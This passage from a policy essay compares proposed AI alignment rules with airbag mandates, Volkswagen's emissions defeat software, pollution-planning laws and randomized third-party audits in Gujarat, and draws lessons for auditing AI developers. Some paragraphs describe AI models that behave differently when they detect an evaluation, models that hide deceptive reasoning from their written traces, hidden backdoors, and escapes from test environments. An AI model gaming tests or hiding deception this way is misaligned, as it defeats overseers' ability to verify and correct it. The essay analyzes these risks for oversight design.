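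The main text of the 2025 standard no longer contains the sentence, and the 31 risks it lists do not include a model escaping human control. Both documents also define generative AI services as services to the public, so they do little about a model that a company uses only internally.

The closest binding practice concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Like a deceptive model, a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. The 2025 standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. But under its assessment method, evaluators check only that the developer has a detection method and records of using it. The method sets no pass mark and requires no independent search for backdoors. For attacks that hijack a model through its inputs, evaluators similarly check for a monitoring system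 and logs.

TC260 has also published an AI Safety Governance Framework, and its second version, from September 2025, discusses loss of control. The framework is guidance, and developers do not have to follow it to get approval to release a model. A Chinese developer whose leaders do not believe loss of control is a real risk can therefore release a chatbot under the filing test without testing for it.

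## Airbags and diesel emissions in the car industry

Carmakers have worked under binding safety and pollution rules since the 1960s, long enough to see the results. The heads of the American companies fought an airbag requirement for most of two decades, but their companies later fitted airbags to every car and boasted about them. Volkswagen accepted the limits on diesel exhaust and advertised its diesels as clean, but sold about 11 million cars with software that detected the official emissions test so that they would pass it.

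### The fight over airbags

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required carmakers to install seat belts in all cars. Few people wore them, so in 1970 the department added passive restraints to the standard. These protect people in a crash without any action on their part. The two kinds were airbags and automatic belts, which were fixed to the door and closed around the occupant.

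On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II and Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, spent about half an hour in the Oval Office asking President Nixon for regulatory relief. Archivists later transcribed a tape of the meeting because of a court order in a lawsuit against General Motors, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*. Iacocca argued mainly about cost. Ford's cheapest car, the Pinto, sold for $1,919, and he predicted that inflation and new rules would push the price closer to $3,000 by 1975, which would help Japanese rivals. In the transcript published with PBS's *Rollover*, he also says that thousands of customers wrote to Ford about repairs but never about safety.

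He called shoulder harnesses and headrests "complete wastes of money". He was wrong about the harnesses, since the road safety regulator NHTSA later found that lap-and-shoulder belts cut the risk of fatal injury in the front seats by 45%. He doubted that the benefit was worth the price and that buyers would pay it, but he did not deny that people were dying or that safety equipment could save them. The leaders of a risk-skeptical AI developer go further and doubt that the danger is real.

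Nixon described his own views as "extremely pro-business" and promised to look into the airbag rule, which his transportation secretary, John Volpe, strongly supported, as PBS notes. The transcript does not show what he did next. In 1972, the department postponed full passive protection until August 1975 and let carmakers fit an ignition interlock in the meantime, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants fastened their belts. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) recounts that Ford had petitioned for exactly this in 1970. Drivers hated the interlock and often disconnected the wires, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974.

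| Year | Fate of the passive-restraint requirement |
|---|---|
| 1970 | The department adds it to Standard 208 |
| 1972 | The department sets a deadline of August 1975 and allows interlocks until then |
| 1976 | Secretary Coleman suspends it, expecting the public to resist |
| 1977 | Secretary Adams reinstates it for model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | NHTSA delays it, then repeals it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules the repeal unlawful |
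| 1984 | Secretary Dole phases it in over model years 1987 to 1990 |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags specifically |

Carmakers and supporters of airbags never agreed on what an airbag would cost. Between 1976 and 1982 the industry's estimates averaged $1,032 in 2002 dollars, while those of regulators, insurers and other supporters averaged $474. In a study published in 2000, engineers took apart a Ford Taurus and priced its airbag system at $389. Much of the gap came from assumptions about how many airbags would be made. General Motors' figures, which a consumer group obtained from the government, ranged from $581 for 400,000 cars to $206 for 3.5 million. A company that planned to comply by fitting automatic belts could honestly assume that it would make few airbags, and then cite the resulting high price as a reason not to make more.

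The evidence on demand for airbags was also unclear. General Motors offered them as an option from 1974 to 1976 and sold just over 10,000 cars with them, though it had expected to sell 300,000 or more. The company blamed a lack of interest, but a *Wall Street Journal* survey at the time, which Abeles and colleagues describe, found that dealers rarely mentioned the option and often talked customers out of it.

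### A repeal that the courts rejected

When the department reinstated the requirement in 1977, it expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and occupants could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might barely increase belt use, so it repealed the whole requirement.

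The detachable belt is this dispute's closest example of compliance on paper. It met the standard, and any inspector could see it in the car, but it protected nobody once the driver had unhooked it. NHTSA had approved the feature at a manufacturer's request, after assurances that it would not reduce safety.

Writing for the Supreme Court's majority in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, White (1983) held that a fault in one way of complying with a rule was a reason to disallow that method, but did not by itself justify dropping the rule. NHTSA's repeal contained "not one sentence" on requiring airbags alone. All nine justices agreed on this point. Four thought that NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts, but the other five disagreed. White also accused the industry of waging "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag.

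The decision required the agency to give proper reasons for abandoning a rule, though it didn't order anybody to fit airbags. Having to give reasons made it harder for a new administration to drop a rule just because the industry disliked it. The voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies has no such protection.

### How carmakers came to sell safety

Secretary Dole's 1984 rule required passive restraints in 10% of cars in model year 1987, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all of them in 1990. Carmakers could comply with automatic belts, but each car with an airbag earned extra credit. The requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed qualifying seat-belt laws by April 1989. Dole declined to make airbags mandatory, partly because she feared a public backlash. She expected competition, liability and pride in the product to stop carmakers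 from always choosing the cheapest device.

At first most carmakers chose automatic belts. About 6 million new cars in model year 1990 had them, and 2.3 million had a driver's airbag. But buyers disliked the belts, which had disappeared from new cars by 1995. Congress passed an airbag mandate in 1991, which took full effect for cars built from September 1997 and for light trucks a year later. Abeles and colleagues judge that widespread adoption was by then "virtually a foregone conclusion".

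Iacocca went from opposing airbags to promoting them during the phase-in. He had said in 1972 that safety doesn't sell, and he still rejected airbags in his 1984 autobiography. In 1988, as chairman of Chrysler, he committed the company to them with an advertisement asking who says "you can't teach an old dog new tricks", as Stars and Stripes (1990) reported. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its 1990 cars, although automatic belts would have been cheaper and also legal. Its advertisements showed an airbag-equipped car ramming a brick wall, survivors of real crashes talking with Iacocca, and two stunt drivers walking away from a head-on collision, according to The Daily Tar Heel (1991).

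Stars and Stripes attributes the conversion to buyers increasingly wanting safer cars and to airbags having become cheaper and more reliable, although the conversion came four years after the 1984 rule and so looks like belief following compliance. Mercedes had featured airbags in its American advertising from 1984, before it had to fit them, and by 1989 it was reportedly making money on them. In surveys from the 1980s, fewer than one buyer in ten valued safety above a car's other qualities, compared with about a third in another firm's surveys from 1996 on.

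The rule probably helped to lower the added cost of airbags and increase demand for them. Once every car needed some passive restraint, an airbag cost a company only the difference between an airbag and an automatic belt, which means a smaller C − c in the cost model. Guaranteed sales let suppliers build at volume. Once millions of people had airbags, some survived crashes and told reporters. A head-on collision between two Chrysler Le Barons on a Virginia highway, which left both drivers with minimal injuries, helped convince Americans that airbags were essential, according to CNNMoney's *1989 Chrysler Le Baron Convertible* (2009). Accepting a safety award for Chrysler's airbags, Iacocca said that they had "flat out saved people's lives" (quoted in Nader, *Airbags and Nixon*).

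Evidence that safety could sell most likely changed Iacocca's public position, and the rule helped to produce that evidence. Alignment rules might produce similar evidence about preventing ordinary failures. If agents that respect limits sell better, sceptical developers can find that out by building them. But a developer that prevented a catastrophe would have no survivors to feature in its advertisements, so its leaders could comply for twenty years without seeing any evidence that changed their minds.

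Carmakers would also have fitted some airbags without a rule, as Mercedes did. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, separate the safety features that companies supplied voluntarily from those they supplied because of federal standards. They attribute 63% of the net benefits between 1968 and 2019 to the standards. This figure covers everything from brakes to door locks, so it doesn't show how much of the airbag's success is due to the law, but it is strong evidence against leaving car safety to the market.

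### Lives saved and lives lost

According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, frontal airbags saved an estimated 27,022 people between 1987 and July 2008. The agency calculates such figures by applying airbags' measured effect, an 11% lower risk of death across all crashes, to the number of people who crashed with an airbag. NHTSA now estimates the total at more than 50,000.

Airbags have saved far fewer lives than supporters promised. In 1977 the agency expected passive restraints to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but the 50,000 lives saved over more than three decades average fewer than 2,000 a year. Part of the shortfall is due to more people wearing seat belts. Only 14% of drivers wore one in 1983, compared with 84% in 2009, so belts now save many of the people regulators had wanted airbags to protect.

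Early airbags also killed people. The bag has to fill before the occupant moves forward, so its surface travels at up to about 150 miles per hour, according to Science Serving Society, a website critical of airbag policy. It can kill anyone already leaning into that space, sometimes in a crash that would otherwise have caused only a bruise. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) confirms 284 such deaths by the start of that year: 180 children, 91 adult drivers, many of them short women sitting close to the wheel, and 13 adult passengers. Overall, airbags saved more than 90 people for each one they killed, but the balance was much worse for children. Science Serving Society estimates that airbags raised the risk of death by 84% for unbelted children, and notes that engineers had worried about this since the late 1960s.

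The critics were therefore right about the danger, although the carmakers' leaders had argued mostly about money. The official test made the danger worse because a car had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man when it hit a barrier, which required a powerful bag. The test included no child dummy. In 1997 NHTSA permitted a milder test, and carmakers made the bags less powerful. A rule issued in 2000 required cars to protect small adults and children as well, and it was phased in from model year 2003. Campaigns also persuaded parents to move children to the back seat. By the end of 2008 investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in cars of model year 2004 or later.

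An outcome rule for AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a regulator scored models on how rarely their written reasoning mentions deceiving the user. A developer could penalize such passages in training, and the model might learn to leave them out while still deceiving users.

### The diesel engines that recognised a test

In the 1971 meeting, Iacocca told Nixon that buyers will "never demand" some things, such as a clean exhaust pipe, and so "for the good of society you need laws". This point matters more for Volkswagen than for Ford. An airbag protects the buyer, whereas cleaner exhaust mostly protects strangers, and the driver cannot tell whether the exhaust is clean.

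Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that damage lungs and help to form smog. Devices in the exhaust system can remove most of them, but these can use more fuel, require extra fluid or wear out other parts. Volkswagen later admitted in its American criminal case that engineers working on a new diesel for the US market realised in 2006 that they could not meet the stricter American limit with an engine that would also attract enough customers, so they wrote software to get it through the test.

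The official test took place in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds while the steering wheel stayed still. The software monitored signals such as steering, speed, running time and air pressure. When they matched the test, it ran the exhaust cleaning in full. On the road it reduced the cleaning, and American regulators said the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 590,000 of the 11 million cars with this software were in the United States.

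The discovery was partly luck. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers from West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. It expected low emissions, which it could cite as an example to European carmakers. The engineers put portable analysers in the back of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW and drove them around California, taking the Passat to Seattle and back. Depending on the route, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the limit was achievable. But both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in California's own laboratory.

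The engineers published their results in 2014 and did not accuse anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. Volkswagen had answered more than a year of questions with excuses, but this threat led it to confess in September 2015.

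In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair about 475,000 American cars, compensate their owners and fund cleaner transport. That is roughly

$14.7 billion ÷ 475,000 ≈ $31,000 per car,

more than a new Jetta cost. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and paid another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Two employees went to prison in the United States. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, of which only €5 million was punishment and the rest took away its gains. Worldwide, the affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

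The sanction was enormous, but it did not deter the cheating because for years detection seemed unlikely. Regulators checked the cars repeatedly, but always with the test that the software recognised.

### Testing on the road

Road tests soon showed that the problem went well beyond one company. In 2016 the British government measured popular diesels from many manufacturers and found average road emissions about six times the laboratory limits, though it found no software like Volkswagen's in other makers' cars. Many of these cars cleaned their exhaust less when the weather was cooler than the laboratory, which manufacturers said protected the engine. Engineers had designed the cars to be clean under test conditions, which did not require software that recognised a test.

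The European Union had been preparing an on-road test since 2011, and the scandal gave it political force. Since September 2017 a new type of car has had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through ordinary traffic in town, in the country and on the motorway, with an analyser attached to the exhaust. Carmakers won a generous allowance at first. A diesel could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or

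2.1 × 80 = 168 mg/km.

The factor fell to 1.5 for new types in 2020 and then to 1.43. The EU also gave the Commission power to have cars on the market tested and to fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. Within days of the confession, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests under driving conditions it would not announce in advance.

In road measurements since then, diesels approved under the European road test generally emit far less nitrogen oxide than those approved just before it, and many stay below 80 milligrams per kilometre in normal driving. Emissions can still rise sharply outside the conditions the test covers, such as in severe cold or under very hard acceleration. The industry's engineers could evidently have built cleaner cars earlier, but they did so only after regulators began testing emissions on the road.

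### Alignment practices of each kind

An inspector can look for an airbag in any car, and crash-testing a few cars shows whether that model of airbag works. Regulators inferred low diesel emissions from how cars behaved in a test. Most alignment practices have a part that regulators could inspect directly and a part they would have to infer from behaviour in tests.

| Practice | What an inspector can check directly | What remains an inference |
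|---|---|---|
| Test environment with no route to the internet | Connections and permissions, with experts trying to get out | That no route remains which the experts missed |
| Human approval before an irreversible action | Whether the software blocks the action until somebody approves | Whether that person understands the request |
| Training against deception | That the training took place | Whether the model deceives less or hides it better |
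| Minimum score on an honesty test | The score | Honesty outside the test |

The first two are closer to airbags. They would have helped against the break-ins of 2026, and a developer that thinks extinction is science fiction can install them as competently as anyone else. But as with the detachable belt, a log that nobody reads, or an approval button that staff press a thousand times a day, would pass an inspection that checked only whether the equipment was there.

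The lower two are closer to diesel exhaust, and the natural remedy for them is the equivalent of a road test, in which the model is measured in real use or under conditions it cannot distinguish from real use. A regulator could sample records of what agents did for customers and compare them with the developer's test results. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the tests, as it was for the Jetta.

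The comparison with Volkswagen fails in an important respect because people there decided to cheat, and prosecutors used their code, e-mails and colleagues' testimony as evidence. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anybody at the company intending it, as Meta's engineers found when Muse Spark's awareness of being evaluated affected some of its results. There is then no line of code that contains the trick and no employee who can report it. Punishing fraud would do nothing about such a model, because its developer may be as misled as the regulator.

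A rule could avoid the question of intent by holding developers responsible for any gap between how a model behaves in tests and in use, whatever caused it. European limits on road emissions work this way. Lawyers spent years arguing over whether reducing exhaust cleaning in cool weather counted as a forbidden device or legitimate engine protection, but a car that emits too much on its road test fails either way. Developers would object that they cannot promise to remove something they don't know how to find. That is a fair objection to a large fine, but it is much weaker against a requirement to look for gaps and report them.

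Road testing also works better for exhaust than for misalignment. A dirty diesel pollutes on every trip, so an afternoon's driving is enough to expose it. A model's hidden aim might show only in a rare situation, which a sample of routine use would probably miss. A car also doesn't change its emissions when an analyser is attached, unless an engineer has programmed it to. But a capable model with information that regulators sample its work could treat any task as one they might read.

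## What required plans and outside audits changed in other industries

The rules on airbags and exhaust set results that a car had to achieve. Most AI laws so far are softer, requiring plans, disclosure and sometimes an outside check. Governments have long imposed similar duties on polluting factories, and because those factories' emissions are also measured, researchers can see whether the duties changed anything.

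### Two theories of how firms respond

In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of company that break regulations. An amoral calculator breaks a rule when obeying it costs more than the expected penalty. A political citizen generally obeys the law but resists rules its managers consider unreasonable. An incompetent organisation means to obey but fails because it is badly managed.

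In the cost model, a company weighs what it stands to gain and lose, and does serious safety work once faking it becomes expensive enough, whatever its leaders believe. Companies that act as political citizens are harder to predict. They may resist even a duty that costs little because they think it foolish, and heavy-handed enforcement may harden their resistance. The misconfigured test that let a Meta model onto the internet looks more like incompetence, which might be cheaper to fix with advice than with a fine.

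The sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a different conclusion from studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about how employers should prevent it. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which signalled good faith whether or not they changed who got hired. Judges and officials came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, so employers helped to define what the law required of them.

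Edelman's account predicts that an unconvinced AI developer would appoint a safety officer, publish a framework and undergo regular audits, without anyone having to lie. Europe's training summaries, most of which earned a C or a D for usefulness, fit this prediction well. The two theories disagree about the effect of tougher enforcement. On Edelman's account, more inspection of paperwork would mainly improve the paperwork, whereas a calculating company would respond to more inspections by doing more real work.

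### Laws that made factories plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws requiring factories to review their production processes and draw up their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. These laws closely resemble California's SB 53 because the states set neither the goals nor the methods.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants under laws that required them to plan with plants that were not, using data on just over 31,000 plants. The plants that had to plan made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means using or creating less of a harmful substance instead of treating it afterwards.

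The planning duty apparently changed what factories did, which is encouraging for plan-and-disclose rules. A likely reason is that waste costs money. A factory that lets solvent evaporate has already paid for it, and a manager who has to trace where it goes may find savings without caring about the neighbours' air. If so, progress should slow once the factory has made the cheapest changes.

AI developers may find similar savings. A team that has to describe its test environments might notice that a contractor has left one connected to the internet, and fixing that takes little work. But searching for hidden deception brings no such savings, so the factories' response is a poor guide to whether a developer would search thoroughly.

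Another weakness of the evidence, which matters for any law built on disclosure, is that plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register, and only for chemicals they handle in large enough quantities. A plant that drops just below the reporting threshold for a chemical can stop reporting it while still releasing it. This is one reason to check, as Bennear did, whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals.

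Another study of state pollution-prevention programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A factory that expects a check may report pollution it used to leave out. Reports of AI incidents will be just as hard to interpret. If they double after a new law, developers may have lost control of more agents or started keeping better logs.

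Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that planning requirements and similar tools deserve wider use, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental policy to rest on them. California's law on frontier models relies almost entirely on such tools.

### A code that nobody enforced

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole American chemical industry lost public trust. Favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

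The codes required members to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no limits on pollution. A member could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by saving paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to verify. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

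King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code worked anyway. They followed 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme. To compare such different companies, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and line of business would normally emit. They then scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

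Companies with worse scores were more likely to join, as were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. King and Lenox suggest that membership works as a kind of insurance for dirty companies, which can show after an accident that they followed accepted practice. They concede that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully than others.

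After joining, members improved their scores by 0.045 points a year less than other companies did, on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, and they call the finding only "weakly supported". It is safer to conclude that members improved no faster than non-members.

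A comparison with the years before the code gives firmer evidence. After 1990, companies outside the programme cut their toxicity-weighted emissions about 10.8 percentage points a year faster than before. For members the corresponding gain was

10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 percentage points.

The 9.1-point gap remained significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. But the earlier period is short, and something other than the code could have caused the difference between the two groups. The industry as a whole almost halved its toxicity-weighted emissions. King and Lenox suggest that the code helped mainly in a way its members had not promised, by turning public attention on companies that had not joined.

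These results fit both theories. Calculating companies would take the benefits of membership without doing what it requires, and Edelman would expect companies to adopt the visible form of compliance. The results are also a warning about the White House accord, in which the companies are supposed to police one another. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors may penalise each other for breaking a joint agreement. So even a well-meaning signatory might have no lawful way to punish a careless rival.

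King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with the American nuclear industry, whose own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a much better reputation. The institute has twice passed its findings on a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to punish a company and know enough to judge when they should.

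The chemical industry replied to Lenox in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

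### Promises under inspection

Nobody checked the promises companies made under Responsible Care, whereas companies that commit to policing themselves under the Clean Air Act still face government inspectors. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants under the Act and found that plants were more likely to keep such a commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

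A company acting only out of self-interest should be as likely to keep a promise made under threat as one it volunteered. Short and Toffel's explanation is that some companies regulate themselves partly because they think it is right, and that a promise extracted by threats does not draw on this motive. Alternatively, companies that volunteer without being threatened may have been better run to begin with.

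Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel therefore see self-regulation as a useful supplement to ordinary enforcement, but not a replacement for it. This finding is useful to AI regulators because a developer's record is easier to establish than its leaders' beliefs. Mistral and xAI, for example, both missed deadlines they had accepted for publishing a safety framework. Mistral's Mensch dismisses the danger and xAI's Musk fears it, but on this evidence both companies deserve closer inspection than a developer that has kept its word.

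### Auditors that factories could not choose

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which takes pollution readings on three visits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules for auditors were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence.

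Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this arrangement had corrupted the audits. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the readings, and some auditors evidently took none. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, and that 73% were only just within it. Independent engineers measured the same plants and found 59% over the limit.

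Duflo and her colleagues then ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules and left the others with the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings.
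- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The higher fee alone does not explain it either, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the extra pay averaged 21,000.

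About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Firms that calculate whether compliance is in their interest would behave this way, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off as a penalty.

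Edelman's theory partly fits the old system in Gujarat, which had all the visible parts of an audit regime but little of the substance. It fits less well because the regulator was not fooled, and hardly read the audits because it knew they were unreliable. The factories even went to court to have the requirement abolished, on the ground that nobody followed up the reports.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. The changes probably depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and rechecks would do less good if factories could still hire the most lenient auditors. The study also covered only small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, in one state. It is still the strongest evidence here that a rule can change the conduct of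 people who don't want to comply, since nobody had to persuade the auditors or the factory owners of anything.

### Who would audit an AI developer

AI auditing today resembles auditing in Gujarat before the experiment. Developers usually let outsiders see confidential information only under individually negotiated contracts, and they can strongly influence what an assessment covers, when it happens and whether anyone may publish it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these arrangements and proposes stricter ones. Some of its co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits. These staff also know better than most people what developers tend to withhold.

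| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | Proposal for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory | Random assignment | Standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Payment | The factory | Central pool, flat fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the developer, still to be explored |
| Access | Site visits and pollution readings | The same | Model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews |
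| Check on the auditor | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineers repeat one reading in five | A non-profit body that can withdraw accreditation |

The proposal's strongest part is the access it gives auditors, who would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions. They could also set their own criteria instead of accepting the developer's. An auditor who judges a plan against the industry's best practice can object to a weak plan even if the developer follows it faithfully.

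Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much an outsider can rely on the result. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers. It matches the best current practice but still depends heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, audits will therefore work best on developers that doubt the value of alignment practices but are open about how little they do.

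The weakest part of the proposal is how auditors are paid. The proposed overseer would be modelled on the American board that has supervised the auditors of listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that act, companies still pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

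A government could copy the Gujarat design more closely. Every developer above a computing threshold would pay into a pool, and a public body would assign auditors and pay them from it. Developers would object to showing their most valuable secrets to auditors they had not picked. The proposal partly addresses this by letting a few members of the audit team read such material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

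The shortage of auditors is a harder problem. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, but far fewer organisations can competently test a frontier model. If only three were qualified, a developer would soon be assigned the same one again. Random assignment would still help, because the developer could not dismiss an auditor for a harsh report.

Rechecks would not have to be numerous. Suppose an auditor skips ten tests and invents the results, and another team repeats one test in five at random. The chance that it repeats at least one of the invented tests is

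1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

The recheck could be more precise than in Gujarat, where engineers typically returned ten days after the auditor and a factory's emissions might have changed in the meantime. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested, so the second team can run the same test on it.

Accurate reports must also reach somebody who can act on them. Gujarat's factories presumably cut their pollution because a regulator with the power to close them would now learn the truth. Under the White House accord, a company's chosen auditor reports to its board. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to regulators as well, but only "in some cases".

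### What an auditor can measure

All these studies depend on a measurement that everyone involved could accept. Gujarat's limit for particulates is 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. The auditor and the engineer who checks the auditor's work use the same equipment and procedure, so a large, repeated difference between their readings suggests that somebody made up the numbers.

Misalignment has no agreed unit of measurement, so two honest evaluators can disagree about what counts as deception or how hard to try to provoke it. Different results would therefore not show that either evaluator was dishonest. Matching results would not prove much either, because a model that detects the test can produce the same reassuring score for both. Rechecking an auditor's work can catch cheating, but it won't show whether the test measures what it should.

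Even for pollution, people agree more about how much was released than about how harmful it is. King and Lenox based their toxicity weights on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. Those weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer set from the Environmental Protection Agency and 0.13 with a Purdue University set that considered only human health (1 would be perfect agreement). The choice of weights did not change their findings, because the weights were all applied to a count of pounds released. An AI honesty score is not calculated from any comparable physical quantity.

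A Gujarat-style audit should still make false claims rare where an auditor can check the facts directly, such as whether the model on sale is the one that passed the tests and whether the developer ran the evaluations it described.

Without a measurement, it is also hard to learn whether the laws work. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with and without planning laws, and King and Lenox had three years of figures from before Responsible Care began. There are only a handful of frontier developers, most are subject to several of these laws at once, and no public register recorded their models' failures before the laws took effect. A register of escapes from test environments, with the same definition for every developer and outside checks on the logs, would at least let later researchers count one kind of failure.
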